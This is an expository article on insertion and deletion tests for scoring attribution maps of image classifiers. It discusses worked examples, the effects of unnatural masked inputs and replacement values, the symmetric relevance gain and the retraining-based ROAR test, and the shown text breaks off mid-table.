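# Insertion and deletion tests for attribution maps: the objections about unnatural inputs and rank-only scoring

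## What do insertion and deletion tests compute?

Insertion and deletion tests automatically score explanations of a machine-learning model's predictions. Each explanation is a list of numbers, one for each part of the input, meant to show how much that part mattered. A deletion test removes the highest-scoring parts first and records how quickly the model's confidence falls. An insertion test starts from an empty or blurred input, restores the highest-scoring parts first and records how quickly the confidence rises. Researchers mostly apply both tests to image classifiers, though versions exist for video and language models.

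### Attribution maps and faithfulness

The list of numbers is called an attribution map, saliency map, importance map or heatmap. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe it as a vector that distributes credit or blame for one prediction among the input features, which may be pixels, image patches, words or the columns of a table. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, give the example of a small neural network that predicts a batch of concrete will have low compressive strength. The map attributes the prediction to a low cement content and a below-average age, partly offset by a high quantity of blast furnace slag. The map for a photograph is itself a picture, often with the important regions in red.

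Dozens of attribution methods produce such maps. Grad-CAM combines a network's internal feature maps with gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a reference input to the real one. Attribution methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite Krishna and colleagues, who compared six methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. So anyone choosing a method needs a way to tell which maps are better.

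Most people want an attribution map to be faithful, meaning that it accurately reflects what the model does with a particular input. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, list some uses that depend on faithfulness. A clinician may use a map to check whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence. A developer may use one to find the spurious feature behind an error, and an unfaithful map would lead them to fix the wrong thing. In the United States, lenders must give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, and if a model made the decision, those reasons must match what the model did.

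The obvious way to check a map is to show it to people or compare it with outlines they have drawn around the object. This costs money, and *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* (Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère, 2022) adds that most machine-learning researchers have little practice in running experiments on humans. A more serious problem is that people judge whether a map looks plausible to them. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gives the example of a car on a road. If the classifier recognises the car partly by the road, a faithful map will mark the road and score worse when compared with a box drawn around the car. The same paper has a photograph of sheep in which a standard classifier also detects a cow. The map for "cow" picks out the one black sheep, which an annotator asked to outline the cow could not have known to mark.

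### Pixel-flipping

Researchers tested attribution maps on the model itself before the insertion and deletion tests had their present names. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015) introduced an attribution method that passes a prediction's score backwards through the network, layer by layer, until every pixel has a share. Bach and colleagues checked the method on handwritten digits, with pixel values scaled from −1 for white to 1 for black, so that multiplying by −1 turns a white pixel black and a black pixel white.

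They flipped the pixels with the highest scores first and tracked the network's score for the correct digit, averaged over 1,011 images of threes and 983 of fours. The network's score dropped sharply. When they started with the pixels whose scores were closest to zero, it declined very slowly. In another run, on all ten digits, they also flipped randomly picked pixels for comparison.

Bach and colleagues deliberately avoided judging their maps against the outline of the digit. Their results support this choice, because much of the evidence for a three is in the blank gaps on its left side, which distinguish it from an eight. Flipping the highest-scoring pixels of a three turned it into an eight. They also noted that digits were an easy case, because nearly every pixel is either black or white and has a clear opposite. They warned that in photographs, a grey box may hide a flower well enough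 but will not hide a grey road or a koala's fur.

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, carried the method over to colour photographs under the name of region perturbation. The map puts the regions of an image in order, r(1), r(2) and so on to r(L), with the most relevant first. Starting from the intact image x(0) = x, each step destroys the information in one more region:

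x(k) = g(x(k−1), r(k))

Here g overwrites a block of 9 by 9 pixels with random values. The team chose random values to count a region as relevant only if replacing it in arbitrary ways lowers the score. It summarised the result with the area over the perturbation curve, which is the average drop in the classifier's score f, f(x(0)) − f(x(k)), over all steps k from 0 to L and all images. A larger area means a better ordering of the regions.

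The experiment used 5,040 images from each of three collections and perturbed the first 100 regions of each image, 15.7% of its surface. It also introduced a control that is still in use, a random ranking of the regions. A map that cannot beat a random ranking gives no information about which regions matter. One of the three methods, simple gradients, scored below random on one collection, the scene photographs of SUN397. Samek and colleagues attributed this to the classifier having been trained on a different collection, so that the gradients described its behaviour on inputs its training had not prepared it for.

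### The two tests in the RISE paper

Current practice follows Petsiuk and colleagues, who proposed the RISE attribution method and the two tests to evaluate it. RISE applies thousands of random masks to an image, one at a time, and records the model's probability for the class under each. It then averages the masks, weighted by those probabilities. Neither RISE nor the tests need access to the model's internals.

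The deletion test runs as follows:

1. Run the model on the intact image and record its probability for the class that the map explains.
2. Sort the pixels from the highest attribution score to the lowest.
3. Set the next N pixels in that order to zero, run the model again and record the new probability.
4. Repeat until every pixel is zero.
5. Plot the probabilities against the fraction of pixels removed, and take the area under the curve (AUC).

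A steep early fall leaves little area under the curve, so a low deletion AUC is good. The insertion test uses the same order but starts with a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores N original pixels at a time until the image is whole. For this test a high AUC is good, because the curve should rise steeply early on.

Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, write the altered images compactly. Let x be the image, n the number of features, and b the replacement image (all black, a mean colour, or a blurred copy of x). Many papers call b the baseline. Let M(k) be a mask that equals 1 on the k highest-ranked features and 0 elsewhere, and let ⊙ mean multiplication pixel by pixel. Then after k steps:

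deletion image: D(k) = (1 − M(k)) ⊙ x + M(k) ⊙ b

insertion image: I(k) = M(k) ⊙ x + (1 − M(k)) ⊙ b

The curve h(k) is the model's score f(D(k)) or f(I(k)) for the class, with k running from 0 to n. One common way to get the area is the trapezoidal rule, which joins neighbouring points by straight lines:

AUC = (1/n) × [h(0)/2 + h(1) + … + h(n−1) + h(n)/2]

Schinagl and colleagues instead take the plain average of h(1) to h(n). The two results differ by (h(0) − h(n))/(2n). Since h(0) and h(n) are the same for every map of a given image, the choice never changes which map scores best. It does shift the scores when the steps are coarse, which is one reason to be careful when comparing them across papers.

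In the original experiments on ImageNet photographs with the ResNet-50 classifier, RISE had a lower deletion AUC than Grad-CAM (0.108 against 0.123) and a higher insertion AUC (0.727 against 0.677). RISE also did better on the second classifier.

### What replaces a removed pixel

An image classifier needs a full grid of pixels, so a test can't remove a pixel without replacing it with something. Petsiuk and colleagues considered setting pixels to zero or a constant grey, blurring them, and cropping the image, and observed that any of these methods can create false evidence. For example, if an insertion test pastes an oval region onto a plain canvas, the classifier may give "balloon" a high probability because of the outline the test created, whatever the region contains.

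This is why they start insertion from a blurred image. Blurring removes most of the fine detail without putting a sharp edge around each restored region, which reduces the balloon problem. They also mention that blurring raises insertion scores for all methods.

For deletion they used a constant value instead of a blur. The aim is to make the classifier fail as fast as possible, and blurring a small region does not do this because a good classifier fills in the missing detail from the surroundings and from the coarse light and dark that remain after blurring.

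Both reasons are sensible but practical, and they favor opposite trade-offs. Blurring avoids the hard edges that a constant value leaves, but it removes less information. So in their standard form the two tests define an absent pixel differently. Petsiuk and colleagues used the balloon to illustrate the danger of false evidence but did not measure how often it occurs.

### An example with four patches

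Suppose a toy model scores an image by adding the contributions of its four patches, A, B, C and D, which are 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. A replaced patch contributes nothing, so the intact image scores 1 and an image with every patch replaced scores 0.

There is little dispute about the correct map for a model of this kind. Samek and colleagues note in their 2020 review that Shapley values, a game-theory scheme for dividing a joint payoff among players, give each feature exactly its own term in the sum. The correct order is A, B, C, D.

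| Steps taken | Deletion, most relevant first | Deletion, least relevant first | Insertion, most relevant first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AUC | 0.3125 | 0.6875 | 0.6875 |

For the first column the trapezoidal rule gives (0.5 + 0.50 + 0.20 + 0.05 + 0)/4 = 0.3125, the best possible deletion score. The reverse order gives 0.6875, the worst, and a random ranking averages 0.5. Small mistakes raise the score only slightly. A map that swaps C and D scores 0.3375, and one that swaps A and B scores 0.3625.

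For any additive model whose replaced features contribute nothing, the whole calculation collapses into one line. If feature j contributes c(j) and the map places it at rank r(j), then

deletion AUC = (1/n) × sum over j of c(j) × (r(j) − ½)

The contributions c(j) come from the model. The map enters only through the ranks.

The last two columns of the table have the same AUC because the insertion column, read from bottom to top, is 1, 0.95, 0.80, 0.50, 0, which is least-relevant-first deletion. An insertion test that has restored the top k features gives the model the same image as a deletion test that has removed the bottom n − k, provided that both use the same replacement value. This holds for every model, additive or not. Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026), in *READ*, leave out least-relevant-first deletion for this reason. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe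 in Faithfulness*, prove a matching identity between insertion and deletion curves. Their deletion formula keeps the top-ranked features, so it also describes least-relevant-first deletion. They note that the identity fails in the usual set-up, where deletion uses zeros and insertion uses blur.

In the toy model, the AUC for most-relevant-first deletion is 1 minus the insertion AUC, but only because the model is additive. Suppose instead that A and B show the same thing, that either one is enough for a score of 1, and that C and D do nothing. Deleting A changes nothing because B is still there, so the deletion curve is 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, with an AUC of 0.375. Inserting A is enough to raise the score to 1, so the insertion curve is 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, with an AUC of 0.875. The two AUCs no longer add up to 1. Insertion measures whether the top features are sufficient for the prediction, and deletion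 measures whether the prediction holds without them. When evidence is redundant, a feature can be sufficient without being necessary, which is a good reason to report both AUCs.

### The tests in 2026

Insertion and deletion are still the usual tests eight years later. Schinagl and colleagues call them "common and widely-used", and *MorphoSHAP* (2026), which attributes predictions to shapes instead of pixels, calls them the standard metrics. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) applies both to classifiers of breast MRI scans. In *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat the two curves as the operational test of faithfulness and extend them to language models that take images as input, where the probability of the model's answer replaces the class score.

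*A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia, 2026) studies attribution for images of up to several billion pixels and uses a deletion test on its high-resolution photographs and tissue crops. It keeps the random control, which proved useful on photographs of industrial defects. The random map had a deletion score of 0.927 and RISE had a better score of 0.793, but LIME, a popular method that fits a simple linear model around one prediction, did worse than random.

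Schinagl et al. and Møller et al. each train a network to produce maps that directly optimise the insertion or deletion AUC. Sorting has no useful gradient, so both groups replace it with a smooth approximation during training. This is an efficient way to get faithful maps if the AUC measures faithfulness well. Otherwise, training will optimise the maps for whatever the AUC measures instead.

Not all papers use "deletion" for the same procedure. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) removes the least relevant pixels first, so a higher deletion AUC is better. It fills the removed pixels with the mean colour and stops at 90%. Trędowicz and colleagues, who work on video, report the insertion AUC minus the deletion AUC. To interpret a deletion score, a reader needs to know the order of removal, the replacement value and the step size.

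Gomez and colleagues paired two objections to the tests that have persisted since. The first is that masking and blurring produce out-of-distribution inputs, images unlike those the model was trained on, so its responses to them may not reflect how it behaves on ordinary images. The second is that the score is rank-only, so changing the attribution values does not affect it as long as their order stays the same. The second objection is true by construction, as the formula for the additive model shows, but how much it matters is still open. Only experiments can settle whether unnatural images distort the scores in practice.

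## Are the altered images unnatural to the model, and does it matter?

An image classifier learns from ordinary photographs, but insertion and deletion tests run it on photographs with parts blacked out, or on blurred ones with a few sharp patches. Suppose blacking out the top-ranked 20% of pixels in a picture of a finch cuts the model's confidence from 0.9 to 0.3. Those pixels may have held the evidence for "finch", as the test assumes. Or the classifier may behave erratically whenever large black shapes appear, in which case its confidence would have dropped wherever they were placed. The deletion curve records only the total drop, so it doesn't show how much came from lost information and how much from the unnatural input.

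Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) made this argument early, in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph, their ResNet-50 classified only 0.5% of the photographs correctly, but networks that they trained on such images reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still held plenty of information that the original network could not use.

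The objection holds only if the altered images are unusual to the model, not just odd to a person, and this changes the model's output. If the effect lowered every attribution map's curve by the same amount at each step, all the scores would be wrong but the best map would still score best. Unusual inputs can make the wrong map score best only if their effect on the output depends on which pixels are removed.

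### Distance from ordinary images

Gomez and colleagues pointed out that the usual ways of varying training images, such as random crops, horizontal flips and colour changes, don't resemble masking or blurring. To look for the difference inside a network, they ran 100 bird photographs from the CUB-200-2011 dataset through both tests, ordering the pixels with Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM. At each stage they recorded the representation inside a ResNet50, a long list of numbers that the network computes on the way to its answer. They then used UMAP, which turns such lists into points on a plane, to plot the altered images alongside 500 intact ones.

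As deletion proceeded, the points left the cloud of intact images and converged on a single spot. This was inevitable because every image ends up plain black, but the points already lay well away from the cloud when only 40% of the image was black. Blurred images also left the cloud but seemed to stay closer to it, probably because blurring preserves an image's coarse light and dark. Gomez and colleagues also suggested that the effect occurs because classifiers learn that every image contains an object to name, and the tests remove that object.

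The gap in the plot is reasonable evidence that the network represents masked images differently from intact ones, but its width means little, and the comparison between masking and blurring depends on that width. Jeon, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, warn that UMAP often misrepresents the original distances between clusters, and that people often use it to judge those distances anyway. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) reports that on some datasets the clusters and outliers also change from run to run. The plot also doesn't show that the network's output is unreliable, because a network could represent a black patch as a distinct feature and still classify the rest of the picture sensibly.

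Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, avoided the flattening by measuring how far an altered image is from its nearest training image in the network's own representation. They tracked this distance through the tests for 11 replacement values, including zero, the mean colour of the dataset or of the image, a random colour, two kinds of noise, shuffled pixels, and images with scrambled frequency components. Some replacements moved the image much further from the training data than others.

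They also estimated how much information each replacement removed by measuring how far it lowered the network's logits, the raw class scores that the network converts into probabilities. The standard replacements that removed more information also took the image further from the training data. Picard and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between removing information and staying close to the training data. But the two measures may not be fully independent. An image's unfamiliarity could itself lower the logits, in which case part of the trade-off would come from how they measured it.

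In one of their simpler checks, which is harder to dispute, they gave a ResNet50V2 images that consisted entirely of a replacement value. For most of the replacements, the network still predicted particular classes with high confidence. The network therefore doesn't treat a black or noisy image as blank, and every insertion curve starts from such an image or a blurred photograph.

How strange an altered image is depends on the model as well as the image, so a person can't tell by eye which altered images a given model will handle well. *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) compared two ResNet50 classifiers trained in different ways. The standard one lost confidence quickly when patches of mean colour covered much of the image. The other still confidently predicted the right class for heavily masked images,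 because it had been trained on elaborately altered images and had learned to ignore uninformative patches. When the gaps were filled with pieces of real photographs instead, confidence fell steeply, even though each piece was natural, because the pieces conflicted with what was left of the original.

### Scattered pixels and connected regions

The most direct evidence that unnatural inputs favour one attribution map over another comes from *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (Wang and Wang, 2022). Wang and Wang ran pixel-flipping on ImageNet photographs with the VGG-16 classifier. They compared six attribution methods with a random ranking, using both zeros and random noise as replacements. In the early steps, masking random pixels lowered the score faster than masking the pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest, so by the test's criterion the random ranking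 was the better explanation. Its advantage shrank as the masked area grew.

Plain gradients, Guided Backpropagation and DeConvNet consistently beat the other three methods. They give their highest attributions to isolated pixels scattered over the image, much as a random ranking does, while Grad-CAM and the other two mark connected regions. Wang and Wang suspected that the scatter itself was lowering the test score.

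To test this, they took the N pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest, with N between 15,000 and 30,000 out of the image's 50,176, and masked n of them in random order. This scattered the masked pixels within the region that Grad-CAM ranked highest. The hybrid lowered the score faster than either Grad-CAM's own order or fully random masking. Its advantage over Grad-CAM peaked when about half of the N pixels were masked, then faded as n approached N, where both procedures mask the same pixels.

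Shuffling discards Grad-CAM's ordering of the pixels within the region. If the test measured only the quality of that order, and the order was any good, shuffling should have made the score worse. It made the score better, so the pattern of the holes must matter as well as their location. Some of the extra fall could still be a real loss of information, because 9,000 holes spread over a region of 12,000 pixels touch more of the object than a solid block of 9,000. Wang and Wang concede that they could not vary the area, the isolation of the pixels and their number separately. But even if some of the loss is real, a test that removes single pixels favours methods that produce speckled maps, whether or not those maps are more faithful.

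This also complicates the random control. A random ranking of single pixels scatters the deletions across the image, which makes the control harder to beat than it should be. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) used this control on a dataset of semiconductor wafers. For a DenseNet121 classifier, the heatmaps had a deletion AUC of 0.544, worse than the 0.508 of random pixels. The heatmaps could be wrong, or removing their connected regions could disrupt the network less than removing scattered pixels does. For a small vision transformer, a method that traces attention through the layers had a better deletion AUC than random pixels, 0.221 against 0.480. That result is more convincing because scatter, if anything, helps the random ranking. Researchers can reduce the problem by removing patches of equal size for both the map and the control.

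### Four ways of removing a patch from a breast scan

The breast MRI study in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* compared four ways of removing patches, using one transformer that classifies scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. For each method, the study deleted patches from 116 test cases in steps of 5%. The "black" and "white" methods replaced patches with values ten standard deviations below and above the mean, which lay outside the range of intensities in the test scans. The third method used the lowest intensity in each scan. The fourth was attention masking, which makes the transformer leave a patch out of its computations. The table gives the deletion AUC, where lower is better.

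| Removal | Random order | Best method | Worst method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.346 | 0.358 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.383 |
| Lowest intensity in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.388 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

Under black masking the test is close to useless, because the attribution methods score within about 0.01 of a random order and some do no better than it. A model that gave the same output for every scan would score one third, averaged over three classes. The black-masking scores are only slightly higher, which would fit a model whose output stops depending on the scan soon after the first black patches appear, so that the order of the remaining patches hardly matters.

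With attention masking, the random order scores 0.512 and every method does clearly better. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* attributes the near-random results to out-of-distribution artefacts and extends this explanation to fixed intensities in general. Its results support the explanation only for black patches. With white patches, which are just as extreme, even the worst method has a lower AUC than random, and the gap between the methods and random is even wider at the lowest intensity in the scan.

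The study's conclusion that the ranking of methods depends strongly on how the patches are removed seems overstated given the results in the table. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout take the first two places under all four kinds of removal, and where they swap places their confidence intervals overlap. The kind of removal mainly affects how well the test separates good methods from random ones. For this model, a harsh replacement value weakened that separation but did not change which method ranked first.

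These results are tentative, since the classifier's accuracy was 0.57 and the study covers one task and one architecture. An explanation can still be faithful to a weak classifier, because it only has to reflect what the model does, right or wrong. But if the model's confidence is low to begin with, it has less room to fall in a deletion test. The paper also gives the GMAR method two different scores under attention masking, 0.412 in one comparison and about 0.446 in another. Wider separation between methods doesn't prove that the separation is correct, since Wang and Wang's speckled maps were also separated from Grad-CAM.

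### Rankings that change with the replacement value

Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, show how much the replacement value can matter. A classifier labelled a photograph of a husky "Eskimo dog" with 83% probability. They divided the photograph into segments and hid all but one of them. The probability was still 77% when they filled each hidden segment with its own mean colour, but only 9% when they filled the hidden segments with black. The mean colours had left enough of the edges and shading for the classifier to recognise the dog. A deletion test that used mean colours would therefore suggest that almost nothing in the photograph matters, while one that used black would suggest that almost everything does.

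Picard and colleagues tested how the choice of replacement value affects comparisons between methods. They scored over 15 attribution methods on more than 2,000 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet50, changing only that value. The ranking by deletion score changed a great deal from one replacement to another, so anyone who wanted a particular method to do well could look for a replacement that favored it.

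It is tempting to treat these changes as proof that unnatural images corrupt the scores. But the same thing happens in a model for which no input is unnatural. Take a linear model with weights 2 and 1, so that f(x) = 2x₁ + x₂, and the input (0.6, 0.9), which scores 2.1. Replacing feature i by a value b lowers the score by

w(i) × (x(i) − b)

With b = 0, removing feature 1 costs 1.2 and removing feature 2 costs 0.9, so the best map puts feature 1 first. With b = 0.5 the costs are 0.2 and 0.4, and the best map puts feature 2 first. The deletion AUCs, which can exceed 1 because the model's output is not a probability, reverse accordingly:

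| Replacement value | Cost of removing feature 1 | Cost of removing feature 2 | AUC, feature 1 first | AUC, feature 2 first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.975 | 1.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.850 | 1.750 |

A linear model responds to a change in a feature in the same way everywhere, so none of this reversal comes from the inputs being unnatural. With one replacement value, the test measures what feature 1 contributes compared with zero, and with the other, what it contributes compared with 0.5. Both quantities are legitimate, and a map that gets one right can get the other wrong.

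Picard and colleagues prove two general results of this kind for linear models. In the first, deleted features are replaced with zero, and the best deletion order runs from the largest w(i) × x(i) to the smallest, though other orders may tie. Four attribution methods produce exactly this order in a linear model: Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients (with zero as its reference input), RISE, and occlusion, which hides one feature at a time.

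In the second result, a "removed" feature keeps its value and gains random noise, uniform between 0 and 1. The best order then depends only on the weights. Picard and colleagues conclude that plain gradients and SmoothGrad, an average of gradients over noisy copies of the input, are optimal, because both rank features from the largest weight to the smallest. Their proof has a sign error. The noise averages one half, so adding it to feature i raises the expected output by w(i)/2. In the example, adding noise to feature 1 raises the expected score from 2.1 to 3.1, while adding it to feature 2 raises the score only to 2.6. Lower scores are better in a deletion test, so the best order starts with the smallest weight, and ranking from the largest weight down gives the worst result. The claim would be correct if the noise had a negative average.

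The mistake doesn't affect their broader point, that different orders score well in a test with zeros and a test with added noise. It also matters little for their experiments, which replaced pixels with uniform noise rather than adding noise to them. In a linear model, this replacement has the same expected effect as setting the pixel to 0.5, the second row of the table.

So a ranking that changes with the replacement value has at least two possible causes. The network's output may be erratic on unnatural images, or the new value may have changed the comparison that defines a feature's importance. Experiments on deep networks show the combined effect. The linear example can't show how much of that effect comes from unnatural images, but it shows that some disagreement would remain even if every altered image were natural.

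### Why insertion looks more stable

For linear models, the best order for insertion depends on the replacement value, just as it does for deletion. With zeros, the order that minimises the deletion score also maximises the insertion score. With the ResNet50, Picard and colleagues found that insertion rankings were much more stable than deletion rankings across the 11 replacement values, over a total of 14,000 explanations. The linear case would suggest that the two are about equally changeable.

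They think this stability has a bad cause. For each test, they found which steps, counting from the first, supplied 80% of the area under the curve, and checked how far the images at those steps were from the training data. About 80% of the insertion score came from out-of-distribution images, while most of the deletion score came from images close to normal.

The shapes of the curves help explain the difference. If confidence collapses early in a deletion test, nearly all of the area under the curve comes from the first, lightly altered images. A good insertion curve rises early and then stays high, so much of its area comes from images that are still mostly replacement pixels.

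According to Picard and colleagues, insertion therefore gives the highest score to whichever map returns the network to familiar inputs in the fewest steps. The same maps may do this well whether the starting image is black, grey or noisy, in which case the ranking barely changes. Agreement between replacement values could then come from a shared distortion, so it doesn't show that the ranking is correct.

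This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Picard and colleagues measured where the area under a curve comes from, but a ranking depends on where the curves of different maps diverge, which may be elsewhere. For example, if all the deletion curves were nearly identical over the first few steps, the ranking would depend on later, stranger images, even if they added little area. The results for a vision transformer also show that insertion isn't stable in general. Across 9 replacement values and 6,000 explanations, insertion rankings changed noticeably more than with the ResNet50, and deletion was as unreliable as before. Picard and colleagues suspect the transformer's architecture and the image alterations used in its training are responsible.

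Deletion is somewhat more promising than its unstable rankings suggest. Most of its score comes from near-normal images, so Picard and colleagues think it could be reliable with a replacement image that removes information precisely. They propose one tailored to the network, which offers a better trade-off than the standard replacements.

### Scoring both removal orders together

The order of removal matters as well as the replacement value. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) varied both in a test that removes whole regions at a time from satellite images, and scored each version of the test for reliability. Removing the least relevant regions first and filling them with the mean colour scored 0.75. Removing the most relevant first scored 0.64 with the mean colour, 0.61 with black and 0.58 with uniform noise. The paper suggests that the mean colour produces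 fewer out-of-distribution images, but changing the order made more difference than changing the fill. The paper attributes this to redundancy, since large parts of a scene can contain the same evidence.

Blücher and colleagues offer the most developed reply to the problem of conflicting rankings. They built 40 versions of the deletion test by combining five kinds of replacement, four patch sizes and the two ResNet50 classifiers, and applied them to 100 ImageNet photographs. These versions produced 17 different rankings of the same attribution methods when they removed the most relevant patches first, and 23 when they removed the least relevant first.

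To understand the disagreement, they removed patches in random order and measured how each version behaved. R is the average area under the resulting curve, and a high R means the model still recognises the original class with much of the image gone. When R was low, the random ranking beat established attribution methods in both removal orders, as it did in Wang and Wang's experiment.

R also limits how informative each removal order can be. Let D be the area under the curve when the most relevant patches are removed first, and L the area when the least relevant are removed first. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so D can improve on the random curve by at most R, and L by at most 1 − R. A harsh replacement pushes R towards 0, which leaves D little room to separate good maps from bad ones, while a mild one pushes R towards 1, which leaves L little room. In the experiments, the spread between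 attribution methods rose with R when the most relevant patches were removed first (a correlation of 0.88) and fell with R when the least relevant were removed first (−0.92). The breast MRI results are also consistent with this, since the random score was lowest under black masking, where the methods scored close together.

Blücher and colleagues therefore add the two improvements over random, and call the sum the symmetric relevance gain:

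(R − D) + (L − R) = L − D

R cancels out. A random map scores 0 on average, and the theoretical maximum is 1 whatever the replacement value. In the four-patch model from the previous section, L is 0.6875 and D is 0.3125, so the correct map scores 0.375. Since removing the least relevant patches first is the same as insertion with the same replacement value, the new measure is the insertion AUC minus the deletion AUC.

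Across the 40 versions it produced only 7 rankings, and the remaining disagreements involved neighbouring or low-ranked methods. The scores also varied less. For layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach and colleagues introduced along with pixel-flipping, the variance across versions was 0.0005, compared with 0.0110 and 0.0128 for the two one-sided measures.

Another of their results suggests that the replacement value need not be the only thing that determines a map's score. Some attribution methods also remove features to compute their maps, and they have an advantage when the test uses the same replacement. Blücher and colleagues estimated Shapley values by removing features, then scored the maps with a test that fills each gap from the surrounding pixels. The maps scored 0.47 when they were computed with the same fill and 0.40 when they were computed with the mean colour, which was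 still better than the 0.35 for layer-wise relevance propagation.

The reply has two weaknesses. The first is that R, which Blücher and colleagues treat as a measure of how reliable a replacement is, can be high either because the model copes well with altered images or because the replacement failed to remove anything. The objection depends on distinguishing these two explanations, and R does not distinguish them. By this measure, Sokol and Flach's husky, still at 77% with all but one segment "hidden", would count as very reliable.

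The other weakness is that subtracting one curve from another removes only what they have in common. If the effect of strangeness depends on how much of the image is missing, it lowers both curves equally at each step and cancels out in L − D. But if it depends on which pixels are missing, as Wang and Wang's experiment suggests, some of it remains. The subtraction also doesn't resolve the ambiguity in the linear model. A map that puts feature 1 first scores 1.125 − 0.975 = 0.15 with zero as the replacement, which is better than random, and 1.750 − 1.850 = −0.10 with 0.5, which is worse than random.

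Picard and colleagues tried the symmetric relevance gain on 12 attribution methods with 10 replacement values. Its rankings still changed with the replacement, and they judged it as unstable as the insertion and deletion tests. They think Blücher and colleagues found it stable because that study didn't include replacements that remove a lot of information. The two findings are compatible, because the measure corrects for differences in how much a replacement lowers the score but not for replacements that imply different answers to what a feature's contribution is. The differences it corrects for seem to account for much of the disagreement among the 40 versions.

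Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne (2025), in *Evaluate with the Inverse*, apply a similar subtraction to quality measures in general. They score a map, reverse its order, score it again and take the difference. On a small dataset with ten features, they checked all 3,628,800 possible orders, and on average the difference ranked 85% of pairs in the same way as the original score. It took more than six random controls per map to match this, so the reversed map is a useful comparison that takes little compute. But agreeing with the original score doesn't make the difference more accurate than that score, and any distortion from unnatural images carries over.

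The freedom to choose these settings can also be abused. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (2024) treats the choice as a form of attack and shows that innocent-looking changes to an evaluation can greatly alter how explanation methods score. It recommends ranking methods across many settings. Some researchers now limit what they claim instead. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter and colleagues (2026) report insertion and deletion scores for a tumour classifier as complementary evidence that depends on how the pixels were removed. Ranking across many settings is the stronger safeguard, because a lucky or dishonest choice of replacement is then much less likely to decide the result. It can't help if all the settings take the model far from its training data, since the rankings may then agree for the same reason that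 Picard and colleagues' insertion rankings did.

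## Does retraining the model solve the problem?

If altered images are a problem because the network never met any in training, the obvious remedy is to train a network on them. Hooker and colleagues built a test on this idea and named it ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It runs as follows:

1. Train a classifier on ordinary images, then compute an attribution map for every image in the training set and the test set.
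2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked share of the pixels with the mean value of each colour channel.
3. Train a new network with the same architecture on the altered training images, starting from random weights.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
5. Train five such networks and average their accuracies, then repeat the procedure for shares of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90%.

As in a deletion test, accuracy should fall steeply when the pixels that a good map ranks highest are removed. But the network has now been retrained on images with patches of mean colour, so unfamiliarity with those patches no longer explains a fall.

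Randomly removing 90% of the pixels, as mentioned in the previous section, cut accuracy from 76.68% on intact ImageNet photographs to 0.5%, and retraining raised it to 63.53%. A deletion test would count the whole 76-point fall as lost information, even though retraining recovered 63 of those points. The unnatural inputs don't explain all of that recovery, though, as the new network may have learned to read sparse pixels in ways that the original never did. Most of the objections to ROAR start from that possibility.

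### An artificial test with a known answer

Hooker and colleagues first tried ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, of which only four carried information about the label:

x = a × z/10 + d × η + ε/10, with y = 1 if z > 0 and y = 0 otherwise

Here z, η and ε are random draws, z determines the label, and the vector a is zero except in its first four entries. They fitted a linear model by least squares and removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the order were good. With retraining, it held steady until 75% of the features were gone and only the four informative ones remained.

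They took this as a failure of testing without retraining, but the equation allows another reading. All 16 features share the noise η, which is about ten times as strong as the signal. A least-squares model will generally give the 12 "uninformative" features non-zero weights because they help it estimate η and subtract it. Removing them takes that correction away, so the fitted model does depend on them. A retrained model can do without them because it can cancel most of the noise using the four informative features alone. The deletion test arguably gave a correct picture of what the fitted model used, while ROAR correctly showed where the data held information on the label.

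### Common methods against a random ranking

The main experiment used ImageNet, Food101 (photographs of food) and Birdsnap (photographs of birds). It compared the attribution methods with two controls that ignore the network: a random ranking and a Sobel filter, which marks edges. The table gives the retrained networks' accuracy on ImageNet, in per cent. Lower accuracy indicates a better map.

| Ranking | 10% removed | 50% removed | 90% removed |
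|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 72.65 | 69.13 | 63.53 |
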